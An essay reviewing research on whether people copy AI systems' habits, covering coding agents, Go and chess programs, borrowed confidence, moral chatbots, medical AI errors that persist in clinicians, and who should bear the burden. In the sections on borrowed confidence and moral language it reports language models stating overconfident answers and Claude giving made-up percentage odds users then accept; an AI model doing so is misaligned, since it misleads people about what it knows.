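*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers review an agent's code carefully rather than trusting it ("vibe coding"). The students in Balepur and colleagues' study were less careful. They accepted every change with one click in 49% of their responses to the agent's edits, and accepted changes file by file in only 14%. Students who went file by file understood their code better, but they also knew more to begin with.

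Careless review is mostly overreliance, but it could become a habit if people began to skim their colleagues' code, or their own, as they skim the agent's. These studies did not test whether that happens, or whether people write less secure code by hand after working with an agent.

Agents may teach good habits too. One developer in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* starts a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code) for each feature, has the agent generate the code, runs unit tests on its small parts, opens a pull request and checks the result by hand before merging. Others write a design document first, because the agent produces bad output without one. These habits would also be safe for a person coding without an agent. Writing tests takes a person longer than it takes an agent, but a person who writes them will catch more faults. The exception is a test that someone writes by running the new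 code and recording whatever it does, since that test will pass even if the code is wrong.

### An experiment on copying

No study appears to have exposed programmers to a particular habit of an agent and then checked for that habit in their unaided work. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) had most of the elements of such a study. Its 173 programmers tried a problem alone, then received an AI solution and revised their own. They took more from the AI's code if it had comments, whatever their expertise. They had the AI's solution in front of them as they revised, so the experiment measured how much of it they accepted. Having them solve a different problem alone after seeing the AI's solution would have come closer to testing imitation.

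A fuller experiment could randomly assign programmers to two versions of the same agent for several weeks. One version would make large changes and merge them once the tests passed, and the other would make small changes and write a test for each. A third group would work with a human colleague who made large changes. To detect copying that people might not notice, each version could also have its own harmless quirk, such as one always using 7 as the random seed and the other always using 19.

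Everyone would then work without AI in a new project with few tests and no existing style to match, first immediately and again a month later. The researchers would record the size of each change, how often people ran or wrote tests, which seed they used, and how many faults reached the merged code. If the two agent groups differed from each other in the same ways their agents did, that would be evidence of imitation. If both groups got worse at debugging by the same amount, deskilling would be the more likely explanation.

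Someone would have to supervise the work done without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, after clearer warnings, about 25% still did. Screen recordings solved the problem in later rounds.

The experiment would also need to be larger than the existing ones. Suppose 30% of people who had worked with the careful agent merged a large change without splitting it, compared with 45% of those who had worked with the other agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 160 people in each group, whereas Shen and Tamkin had 26.

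## Reasoning: shortcuts that work for the system and fail for the person

A programmer who works with an agent can at least read the code it wrote, but someone who asks an AI system a question often sees only the answer, and may learn from how the system answers. The system may take shortcuts that depend on abilities the reader may not have. When it gives an answer without any working, it may have done the working out of sight. Its confident tone may reflect how often it is right. When it applies a rule of thumb at once, it may already have checked that the rule fits the case. When it recommends a step whose benefit appears only much later, it may have looked far enough ahead to carry the plan through.

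### Answers without visible working

Current AI systems can do a long calculation to produce a short answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web and run its own programs, got 98% of the final answers right, for an average of under $3 per problem. Without internet access, it got 92% right.

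One of the problems, from research on black holes, has a single number as its answer. Solving it requires finding a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, adapting the equations to four, and solving them numerically, with care near the points where they break down. One of that paper's own authors needed about a day. A student who sees only the number may think that a good physicist goes straight from the question to the answer. A student who copies that skips the written steps where mistakes show up, much like a programmer who copies an agent's quick edits without its tests.

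A short answer also looks much the same whether or not the system behind it is reliable. In the same test, an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model anyone can download, got only 54% right with internet access. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems for AI, notes that a correct number does not prove that the argument behind it is sound. Some of the remaining failures it reports are missing arguments rather than algebra mistakes.

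Chandra and colleagues note that calculation comes late in physics research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned that question into something they can calculate. They argue that this is why research still needs human experts. A student who gets used to going straight to answers may get little practice at the earlier stages.

Adding an explanation to the answer may not help much. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident than the AI's answer alone did, but no more accurate. However, the experiment measured people's decisions with the AI's help, not whether they could later use its method themselves.

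### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Imitation of stronger machines is easiest to study in board games, because databases record the moves and programs can evaluate them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen, and they rated a move as better when the difference was smaller.

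By this measure, professional play improved little in 66 years, then improved sharply once programs of this strength appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move to leave a familiar sequence reduced the player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points compared with other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.09 points, because other moves had improved by 0.60 points and these new ones by 1.11.

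Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had only memorised the programs' moves by looking for improvement where memory could not help. About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also got better after AlphaGo. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Professionals therefore seem to have learned something about why the programs' moves work, which makes copying them much safer.

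There was no comparison group of professionals without access to these programs, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. But the long flat period before AlphaGo makes a coincidence unlikely.

### Copying a move without the follow-up

Some strong moves are good only for a player who knows what to do next. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the right-hand side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to begin regrouping its pieces on the left. The paper's main line lasts eight White moves and ends with White in a better position. A player who copies the queen move without knowing the plan gives up the capture and may get nothing in return.

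People can also turn a program's play into a rule of thumb. Schut and colleagues mention that people who studied AlphaZero's games noticed its tendency to play near the edges of the board, such as by pushing the outermost pawns. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges a position immediately, with a search through possible continuations. A player who adopts "push the edge pawn" as a rule must rely on their own calculation alone to recognize when the move is a mistake.

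Schut and colleagues also tested whether people could learn such ideas properly. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal workings and kept those that another program could learn and that contained something absent from human games. They made puzzles from these concepts for four of the world's top grandmasters. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose. The researchers picked such strong players partly because they might just be able to grasp these ideas with help.

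Neither study shows what happens to weaker players, because one covers only professionals and the other only four grandmasters. The effect may depend on skill. In an invented example, a plain move gives any player a 55% chance of winning. An ambitious move gives a 65% chance if the player finds all seven correct follow-up moves, but 35% if the player misses any.

| Chance of finding each follow-up move | Chance of finding all seven | Chance of winning with the ambitious move |
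|---|---|---|
| 98% | 87% | 61% |
| 94% | 65% | 54% |
| 90% | 48% | 49% |
| 80% | 21% | 41% |

Copying the ambitious move helps only a player who finds each follow-up more than about 94% of the time. A program's estimate of a move can obscure this because it is based on strong play afterward. A weaker player could therefore win less often by playing moves that KataGo rates highly.

The example may exaggerate the danger, since weaker players usually face weaker opponents, who often fail to punish a mistake. Losing a game also does little harm and gives quick feedback, so a player who keeps losing with a copied opening will probably drop it. Still, a good first step doesn't suit everyone who can copy it. In Brinkmann and colleagues' network game, players who accepted the early losses could easily finish the route, but a chess plan may be too hard for the person who starts it to finish. Developers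 have built chess engines that choose moves a weaker partner can follow up.

### Borrowed confidence

People may pick up an AI system's confidence even when they are less accurate than the system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to guess from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 guesses alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, rating their confidence in each. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, which was reasonable given its accuracy. The same confidence would be too high for people guessing on their own, who were right about 64% of the time.

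While the AI was present, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. After the AI was removed, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. People's accuracy did not change.

It made no significant difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them, or decided while they watched. Li and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of imitation, since the gap shrank even when people only watched. Feedback did matter. Among people who were not told whether their guesses were right, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations with the AI and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. Among those who were told after every guess, it shrank by 0.32, and the change that remained afterwards was not statistically significant. So people may be most likely to keep the confidence they pick up from an AI in work where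 they rarely find out whether they were right.

For most people in the experiment, moving towards the AI's confidence took their own further from their true accuracy, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI while it was present. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first stage, but Li and colleagues found no such relationship in the later stages. Among people the AI advised, those whose confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy also rejected more of its correct advice. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that adopting an AI's confidence may make people less willing to listen to it.

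The experiment had no group that worked without the AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change. The AI's average confidence was also the same for everyone. A stronger test would randomly assign people to AIs that are equally accurate but differ in confidence, similar to the random assignment Yakura and colleagues used with "mug" and "cup".

Two experiments from 2026 found smaller shifts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. They could see the AI's advice, so they may have been relying on it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people trusted their own answers more than the AI's, by 4.21 to 3.41 on a five-point scale. But people who were shown the AI's uncertainty in one particular way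 rated their self-confidence at 4.09, compared with 4.28 in the baseline group. An AI that expresses doubt may therefore make people less sure of themselves too, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Sometimes the AI's confidence is unjustified too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%, and that their overconfidence grew as questions got harder. This overconfidence is a fault whether or not people copy it, but correcting it would not remove the problem in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the AI's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly.

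### Two chatbots with opposed moral principles

People rarely get clear feedback on moral judgements, so they may be slow to notice that a borrowed way of reasoning doesn't suit them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots to test whether people adopt an AI's moral principles. The deontological chatbot reasoned from rules about what people must not do, while the utilitarian one favoured whatever produced the most well-being overall.

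In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed them with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and gave a judgement after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

Someone who refuses to harm one person to help others may be following a rule, or may think the harm would do too little good. To separate these motives, half the dilemmas describe a harm that leads to a better overall result, and half describe a harm that does not. If a person rejects the harm in a share *b* of the first kind and a share *w* of the second, then

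utilitarian inclination *U* = *w* − *b*,
deontological inclination *D* = *b* / (1 − *U*).

For example, a person who rejects 4 of the 10 beneficial harms and 9 of the 10 others has *U* = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and *D* = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The table gives average scores, standardised so that zero is roughly the average for the whole study.

| Chatbot | Inclination measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
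|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Two weeks later, people retained 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian one. Neither chatbot significantly changed the inclination it did not argue for. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large effects. After two weeks, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

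Both groups in this study used a chatbot, but practice can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Memory may explain some of the persistence, because people judged the same dilemmas each time and could have recalled their earlier answers.

The second study did include a group without a chatbot. After working through the dilemmas, 274 people in the United States rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. Compared with the group without a chatbot, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. Those who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination.

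Lyu and colleagues then estimated how much these shifts affected people's views of the policies. The rise in deontological inclination was associated with lower agreement with 10 of the 11 policies, by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, and with less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The researchers suggest that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing find it safer to reject a new policy than to endorse one. The rise in utilitarian inclination had no significant effect on views of any policy, perhaps because people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what the consequences will be.

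These estimates are less reliable than those of the chatbots' effects. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not people's moral inclinations, so something else about a person could affect both their inclinations and their views on policy.

The result reflects persuasion as much as copying, since people discussed each dilemma with the chatbot. But the chatbots never argued about the policies, so people may also have picked up a way of reasoning and applied it to the policies on their own. Testing a chatbot that gave the same verdicts without reasons would help show how much of the effect is imitation.

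### When moral calculation is safe

People answering the dilemmas know what will happen if they act, but in real life they have to estimate it. Suppose an act will kill one person and has a probability *p* of saving five. On average it saves a net 5*p* − 1 lives, so it does more good than harm only if *p* is above 20%. Someone who believes *p* is 50% when it is 10% will go ahead, and each such decision will lead to a net loss of half a life on average. A firm rule against harming people would prevent this.

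Moral calculation can suit a reasoner who estimates consequences well and mislead one who doesn't, even if both have the same values. People are especially likely to misjudge the consequences of an act when they stand to gain from it. We can't assume that an AI system estimates such consequences well either. Its skill at physics is little evidence that it does, because physics problems come with the relevant facts and have checkable answers.

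Firm rules can also suit the AI better than the person. A chatbot usually can't verify who it is talking to, and its policy on a request applies to everyone who makes that request. It may therefore have good reason to follow a strict rule where a friend who knows the people involved would do better to make an exception. Here the person has the advantage over the AI, because they have information it lacks.

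### Taking over an AI's moral language

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models classified and summarised the conversations. In one group of conversations, on topics such as spending, dating and gaming, Claude told users what they "should" and "must" do. Users frequently adopted this language and treated Claude's prescriptions as their own standards.

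Sharma and colleagues do not say how many conversations followed this pattern, which belongs to a wider category in which users hand over moral judgements to the AI. They examined 7,883 conversations in which this was moderate or severe, about 0.5% of the total, and severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand. These shares are small, but at the 0.5% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about half a million moderate or severe cases among them.

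They found no clear case of a user making a moral judgement that went against their own values. They could have detected one only if the user had expressed regret in the same conversation, so they may have missed some. Single conversations also cannot show whether people kept using the AI's moral language afterwards.

In some conversations, Claude gave percentage odds for things it could not know, such as whether someone was in love with the user. Claude has no ability to estimate such odds, so giving them is an error as well as a bad example. But users may not object. Nearly all of those who left moral judgements to the AI had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those where users left moral judgements to the AI got more positive ratings than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings may therefore make them more willing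 to give verdicts.

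## Medicine: errors people keep after the AI is gone

Clinicians and patients may both learn from a medical AI system's example. A clinician who works with one sees it judge hundreds of cases and may start to judge cases the same way. A patient may see only one piece of advice, but can apply it to a later illness or to someone else's. Clinicians can check the AI's example against their training, but any bad habit they pick up affects many more people than a patient's would.

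### Advice that fits one patient

Suppose a 30-year-old woman asks an AI system about chest pain. The system has her medical records and asks her twenty questions. The pain is sharp, it began after she moved some furniture, and it gets worse when she presses on it. She isn't breathless, has never smoked and has no family history of heart disease. The system advises her to rest, and to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than three days.

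In this invented example, 5% of people who ask about chest pain have a dangerous condition, which is odds of 1 to 19. Her history divides those odds by 100, giving 1 to 1,900, or a risk of about 0.05%, so waiting is good advice for her. But she may remember it as "chest pain can wait", and the risk across everyone who asks is 5%. Her father is 64, smokes, and gets a tight feeling in his chest when he climbs stairs. If his history multiplies the original odds by five, they become 5 to 19, a risk of about 21%, and the same system would tell him to get help at once.

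Her rule will often seem to work. If she passes it on to ten people with the ordinary 5% risk, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them has a dangerous condition.

She lacks information, and she could get some of it by copying the system's questions instead of its conclusion. She could also ask the system about her father, but people who think they already know the answer have little reason to ask.

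### A simulated diagnosis with a biased assistant

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it is gone. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light. (The colours were reversed for half the participants.) Everyone practised first, and anyone who couldn't apply the rule dropped out.

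Some participants then saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples, but it was wrongly "positive" for all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so people had time to start trusting the AI.

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, showed overreliance. Those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The other two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a phase without the AI. The table gives the error rates on the critical samples.

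| Experiment | Order of work | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI made several times as many of these errors on their own as people who had not. In the third experiment, their error rate did not fall significantly when they stopped using the AI. People who first worked through forty samples without the AI made just as many errors as those who started with it, once they had it too. Many participants followed the AI even though they knew it was fallible. In the third experiment, 81% said they had noticed mistakes in its advice.

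The unaided phase also included five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not settle. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the others. In the third, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7. Of the results here, this is the most similar to a patient applying old advice to a new illness, because the AI had given no advice on such samples.

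Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have needed time to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The samples with 60% dark cells help to decide between these, because they are exactly as hard to judge as the critical samples but the AI had labelled them correctly. If people were just inattentive, they should have got both kinds wrong about equally often. Instead, they seem to have adopted the AI's particular error. In the unaided phase of the second experiment, the people who had worked with the AI misclassified 18% of the critical samples and only 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells. In the third experiment, the figures were 33% and 1%.

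The participants were volunteers with no medical role, and the disease, the samples and the AI were all invented. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the dermatologist Joseph Kvedar praises the psychology of the design but sees very limited implications for physicians and the tools they use. The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so we can't tell whether the error would have lasted until the next day. No group had a biased human adviser, so we also can't tell whether an AI's errors are more likely to persist than a colleague's.

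The experiments show that errors carry over from the AI to people, but they do not test what happens when people copy an act that is safe only for the AI. For the question of safe examples, this is the more important limit. Calling those samples positive was a mistake for the AI as well as for the people who copied it, so a developer could have removed the problem by correcting the AI.

A small change to the task would test whether people copy judgements that only the AI is in a position to make. The AI could have a blood test for each patient that participants never see, and the results could justify calling the critical samples positive. Anyone who kept calling such samples positive after the AI was gone would be copying a judgement they lacked the evidence to make. People would probably do this at least as readily as Vicente and Matute's participants kept the AI's error, since that error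 contradicted the participants' own instructions.

### Medical students and practising doctors

Medical training does not seem to prevent the effect. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the task with 86 medical students. Once they were working alone, the students who had used the biased AI got 26% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 1% for those who had not. They also put 76% of the ambiguous samples in the category the AI favoured, compared with 39%. On the remaining samples they made almost no errors, compared with about 2% for the other students. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that all of these differences could arise if students who had used the AI now needed fewer dark cells to call a sample positive, since they would then catch more true cases and raise more false alarms.

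An experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, reanalysed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, comes closer to testing a gap in information. In some cases, the correct answer depended on a diagnostic criterion hidden from the 289 medical students who took part. Three groups, 221 students in all, worked with AI advice and then alone. One of these groups had also learned after every case whether they and the AI had been right. Working alone, that group got 56% of the hidden-criterion cases right, compared with 48% for students who had seen only the advice and 46% for those who had also seen the AI's confidence.

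They may have worked out the hidden criterion, or they may just have become more likely to answer "positive", which would also raise their scores because every one of those cases was positive. The second explanation fits the feedback group's worse performance on the cases whose criteria everyone knew, where it scored 74% compared with 78% and 80%. These students may have adopted the AI's conclusion without its reason, much as the woman with chest pain did.

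Experienced doctors can also hold on to an AI's error when the evidence contradicts it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which 105 physicians, with an average of 13 years' experience, each decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw the outcome after each decision.

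Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the right answer was 50 for both. Their own choices made the labels look correct. Patients had a 70% chance of recovering with the drug and a 20% chance without it, so at those treatment rates about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug.

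The labels stayed on the screen throughout, so this is reliance rather than carry-over. But it suggests how an AI's error could outlast the AI. A doctor who had treated these patients would correctly remember that the ones labeled "sensitive" did better.

An AI can also affect judgements that people make before they see its advice on a case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) studied medical AI with class imbalance, where one diagnosis is much more common than another in the training data. The imbalance, combined with people's tendency to neglect how common a disease is, increasingly influenced their decisions, including those they made before the advice appeared.

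### Better habits

Clinicians can pick up good habits in the same way. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on AI Consult, a tool that marks possible errors in red during a patient visit, including errors in history-taking, choice of investigations, diagnosis and treatment. Over time, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before it raised any alert. They still had the tool, so they may partly have been trying to avoid the alerts, but taking a fuller history is good practice for clinicians as well as for AI.

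In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, novices judged 15 cases with an AI's help and then 15 alone. On the cases they judged alone, their calibration score averaged −0.066, compared with −0.093 for people who had never had the AI (scores nearer zero are better). The improvement was small but statistically significant. While they had the AI, they departed from its classification much more when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were evaluating its advice and not just accepting it. Another group, whose AI gave less information, showed no improvement.

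Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that AI-supported training was associated with better colonoscopies when trainees later worked independently. The retrospective study included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result.

### When doctors search less

Experiments that record only a diagnosis miss changes in how clinicians work, such as how long they look at a scan. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, radiologists looking for aneurysms, which are weak spots in the brain's blood vessels, found 97% of them in 136 seconds per scan with AI, compared with 88% in 179 seconds without it. The faster pace is safe while the AI is on, because the AI picks up what a quick look misses, but a radiologist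 who got used to that pace and kept it with the AI off would lose that protection. The risk would be greatest for the least experienced readers, who found only 69% of aneurysms without AI even when they took 228 seconds.

The best-known evidence that something like this happens comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after they introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies from before and 22.4% of the 648 from afterwards. The date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine without it. Even after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the clinics introduced AI.

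Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while a detection system was running. Such a system checks the whole picture and draws a box around anything suspicious, so a doctor can wait for the box. A doctor whose eyes moved as little with the system off would miss growths. This would not be imitation, because the system has no eye movements to copy.

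Doctors who lose skill and doctors who copy a habit from the AI can still show the same fall in detection. Suppose half of all growths are raised and half are flat, and the AI tends to overlook the flat ones. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Doctor working alone | Raised growths found | Flat growths found | All growths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the AI | 80% | 60% | 70% |
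| Afterwards, out of practice at looking | 72% | 54% | 63% |
| Afterwards, having copied the AI's neglect of flat growths | 80% | 46% | 63% |

The last two rows have the same overall rate, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to find out which growths the AI tends to miss and check whether doctors now miss the same kind. Vicente and Matute's task allowed this comparison because people's errors were concentrated on the samples the AI had got wrong. In a clinic, the strongest test would randomly assign doctors to two AI systems that miss different kinds of growth. The remedies also differ, because regular practice without the AI should help a doctor who is out of practice, but one who has learned to ignore flat growths could practise for months without noticing them.

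It is also unclear how much of the Polish fall the AI caused. The clinics carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study has no figures for withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. When the same clinics used the AI in that period, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the rates both with and without the AI.

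The timing of the test also matters. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues removed it altogether before testing their Norwegian doctors again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between before and after almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, but their measure would not have detected a decline in finding smaller polyps.

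In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection held up after clinics introduced AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. However, doctors gain experience over three years in any case, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Biases that are bad for the machine too

An AI can have unsafe habits of its own. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports a study by Wang and Redelmeier in the journal NEJM AI. They wrote ten short clinical cases, each in two versions with the same facts but different wording or order, and had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians. GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten cases, and its bias was often stronger than that of doctors.

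GPT-4 recommended lung surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave the chance of survival, but in only 12% when the case gave the same figures as the chance of death. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among doctors in earlier research. The order of the facts also mattered. GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis if the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time if it began with the patient's long-standing lung disease. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had different biases and did not show the one about surgery.

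Both models are several generations old, so these figures don't measure how biased current systems are. A doctor who picked up such a bias from an AI would be copying a clear fault, one worth correcting even if nobody copied it.

The one case GPT-4 handled well is a better example of a habit that is safe only for the AI. When it interpreted a screening test, it accounted almost perfectly for how common the disease was, which doctors often fail to do. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, a positive result is right 82% of the time, and an AI that works this out will usually treat it as real. A trainee who watches may conclude that a positive result means the patient is ill. In a general practice where 1% of patients have the disease, a positive result is right only 15% of the time.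 The AI would redo the calculation with the new figure, but a trainee who moves there without ever having seen the calculation may still treat a positive result as real.

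## Deciding whether the AI or the person who copies should carry the burden

When people copy an AI that is more capable than they are, either the AI has to work in a way that it doesn't need to, or people have to take care not to follow it. For example, a trainee in general practice who has learned from an AI to treat every positive test as real will tell many healthy people that they are ill. The AI's developer could have made it show its calculation, and the trainee could have asked to see it, but the patients could not have prevented the mistake.

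The three main positions on who should carry the burden are all much older than AI. The first is that harm from copying counts against the original act, just as any other harm would. The second is that adults who copy are responsible for what they do. The third is that anyone with a large audience has special duties.

### Copying as a consequence

The simplest argument for changing the AI is that copying is one of the effects of its behavior. Engineers who decide how sharply an automated car should brake already consider whether the driver behind will stop in time. If they can also foresee that drivers in the next lane will copy the short gap the car leaves to the vehicle ahead, it is hard to see why they should ignore the resulting crashes. On this view, imitation needs no special ethics. Designers estimate how much people will copy the AI and count the effects, including good ones such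 as the improvement in professional Go.

The usual objection is that people are responsible for their own choices, even when others can foresee them. A shop that sells enough kitchen knives can foresee that someone will eventually use one as a weapon, but we blame the attacker, not the shop. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), observe that when lawyers trace a harm back to its causes, they usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act.

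People often copy AI without choosing to or without understanding the risk. A driver beside a platoon may not know that its vehicles brake together by radio. Hardly anyone in Yakura and colleagues' picture game noticed the chatbot's choice of words, so most players can't have decided to adopt it. The objection therefore protects a developer best when the person who copied understood the risk and took it anyway.

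Even if the harm counts, the developer may not be the one who should prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the burden should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. That could be a company that can update a million cars at once, or a driver who only has to slow down.

### Adults who copy

The second position, which starts from respect for adults, holds that people who copy a machine without asking whether they can do what it does are responsible for their own mistake. If a capable system holds back for their sake, it treats everyone like the least careful person watching and helps people less than it could.

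In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered the claim that society may restrain people whose vices harm only themselves, because others might imitate them. He answered that such an example does more good than harm, since anyone who sees the misconduct also sees the painful results that usually follow. A drunkard's neighbours see his ruined health as well as his drinking.

Mill's answer relies on people seeing the painful results of what they might copy, so it fails when an AI can safely do something its imitators can't. Drivers who see a platoon of automated vehicles travelling 0.3 seconds apart see no crash, and people who watch a coding agent skip a check see no lost work. The painful results happen only to the people who copy, and often long afterwards.

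The charge of paternalism also applies to only some cases. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, but many of the people put at risk by copying aren't the ones who copy. The driver who tailgates endangers the family in the car ahead, and the radiologist who searches too quickly endangers the patient. Protecting that family or patient isn't paternalistic. The charge fits better where the copier alone bears the risk, as with a chess player who tries a plan that is too difficult.

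An AI that leaves a longer gap when driving also doesn't interfere with anyone's choices, since drivers can still follow as closely as they like. But if a user asks for a short answer and the AI insists on a long one because short answers might teach bad habits, the user loses something they asked for, perhaps because of what someone else might do.

The more serious objection is that the people the AI would have helped lose that help, even though they may have copied nothing. This objection remains even if nobody's freedom is at stake. Whether it is decisive depends on how large their loss is compared with the harm prevented.

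### Food offered to idols

In the first century, Christians in Corinth disagreed about whether they could eat meat that had been sacrificed to pagan gods. Some argued that the gods did not exist, so the meat was just meat. In the eighth chapter of his first letter to them, Paul agrees about the gods but points out that not everyone in the church is so sure. Someone who used to worship idols might see a confident believer dining in a temple, follow the example, and eat the meat as an act of worship. That person would be acting against their conscience, which Paul regards as ruinous. He says he would rather never eat meat again than cause this.

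The case has much the same structure as the platoon. The act is harmless for a person who knows that idols are nothing, but it harms an observer who copies it without that knowledge. Paul places the burden on the stronger party rather than treating the mistake as the observer's own business, because the weaker party could lose far more than the meal the stronger would give up.

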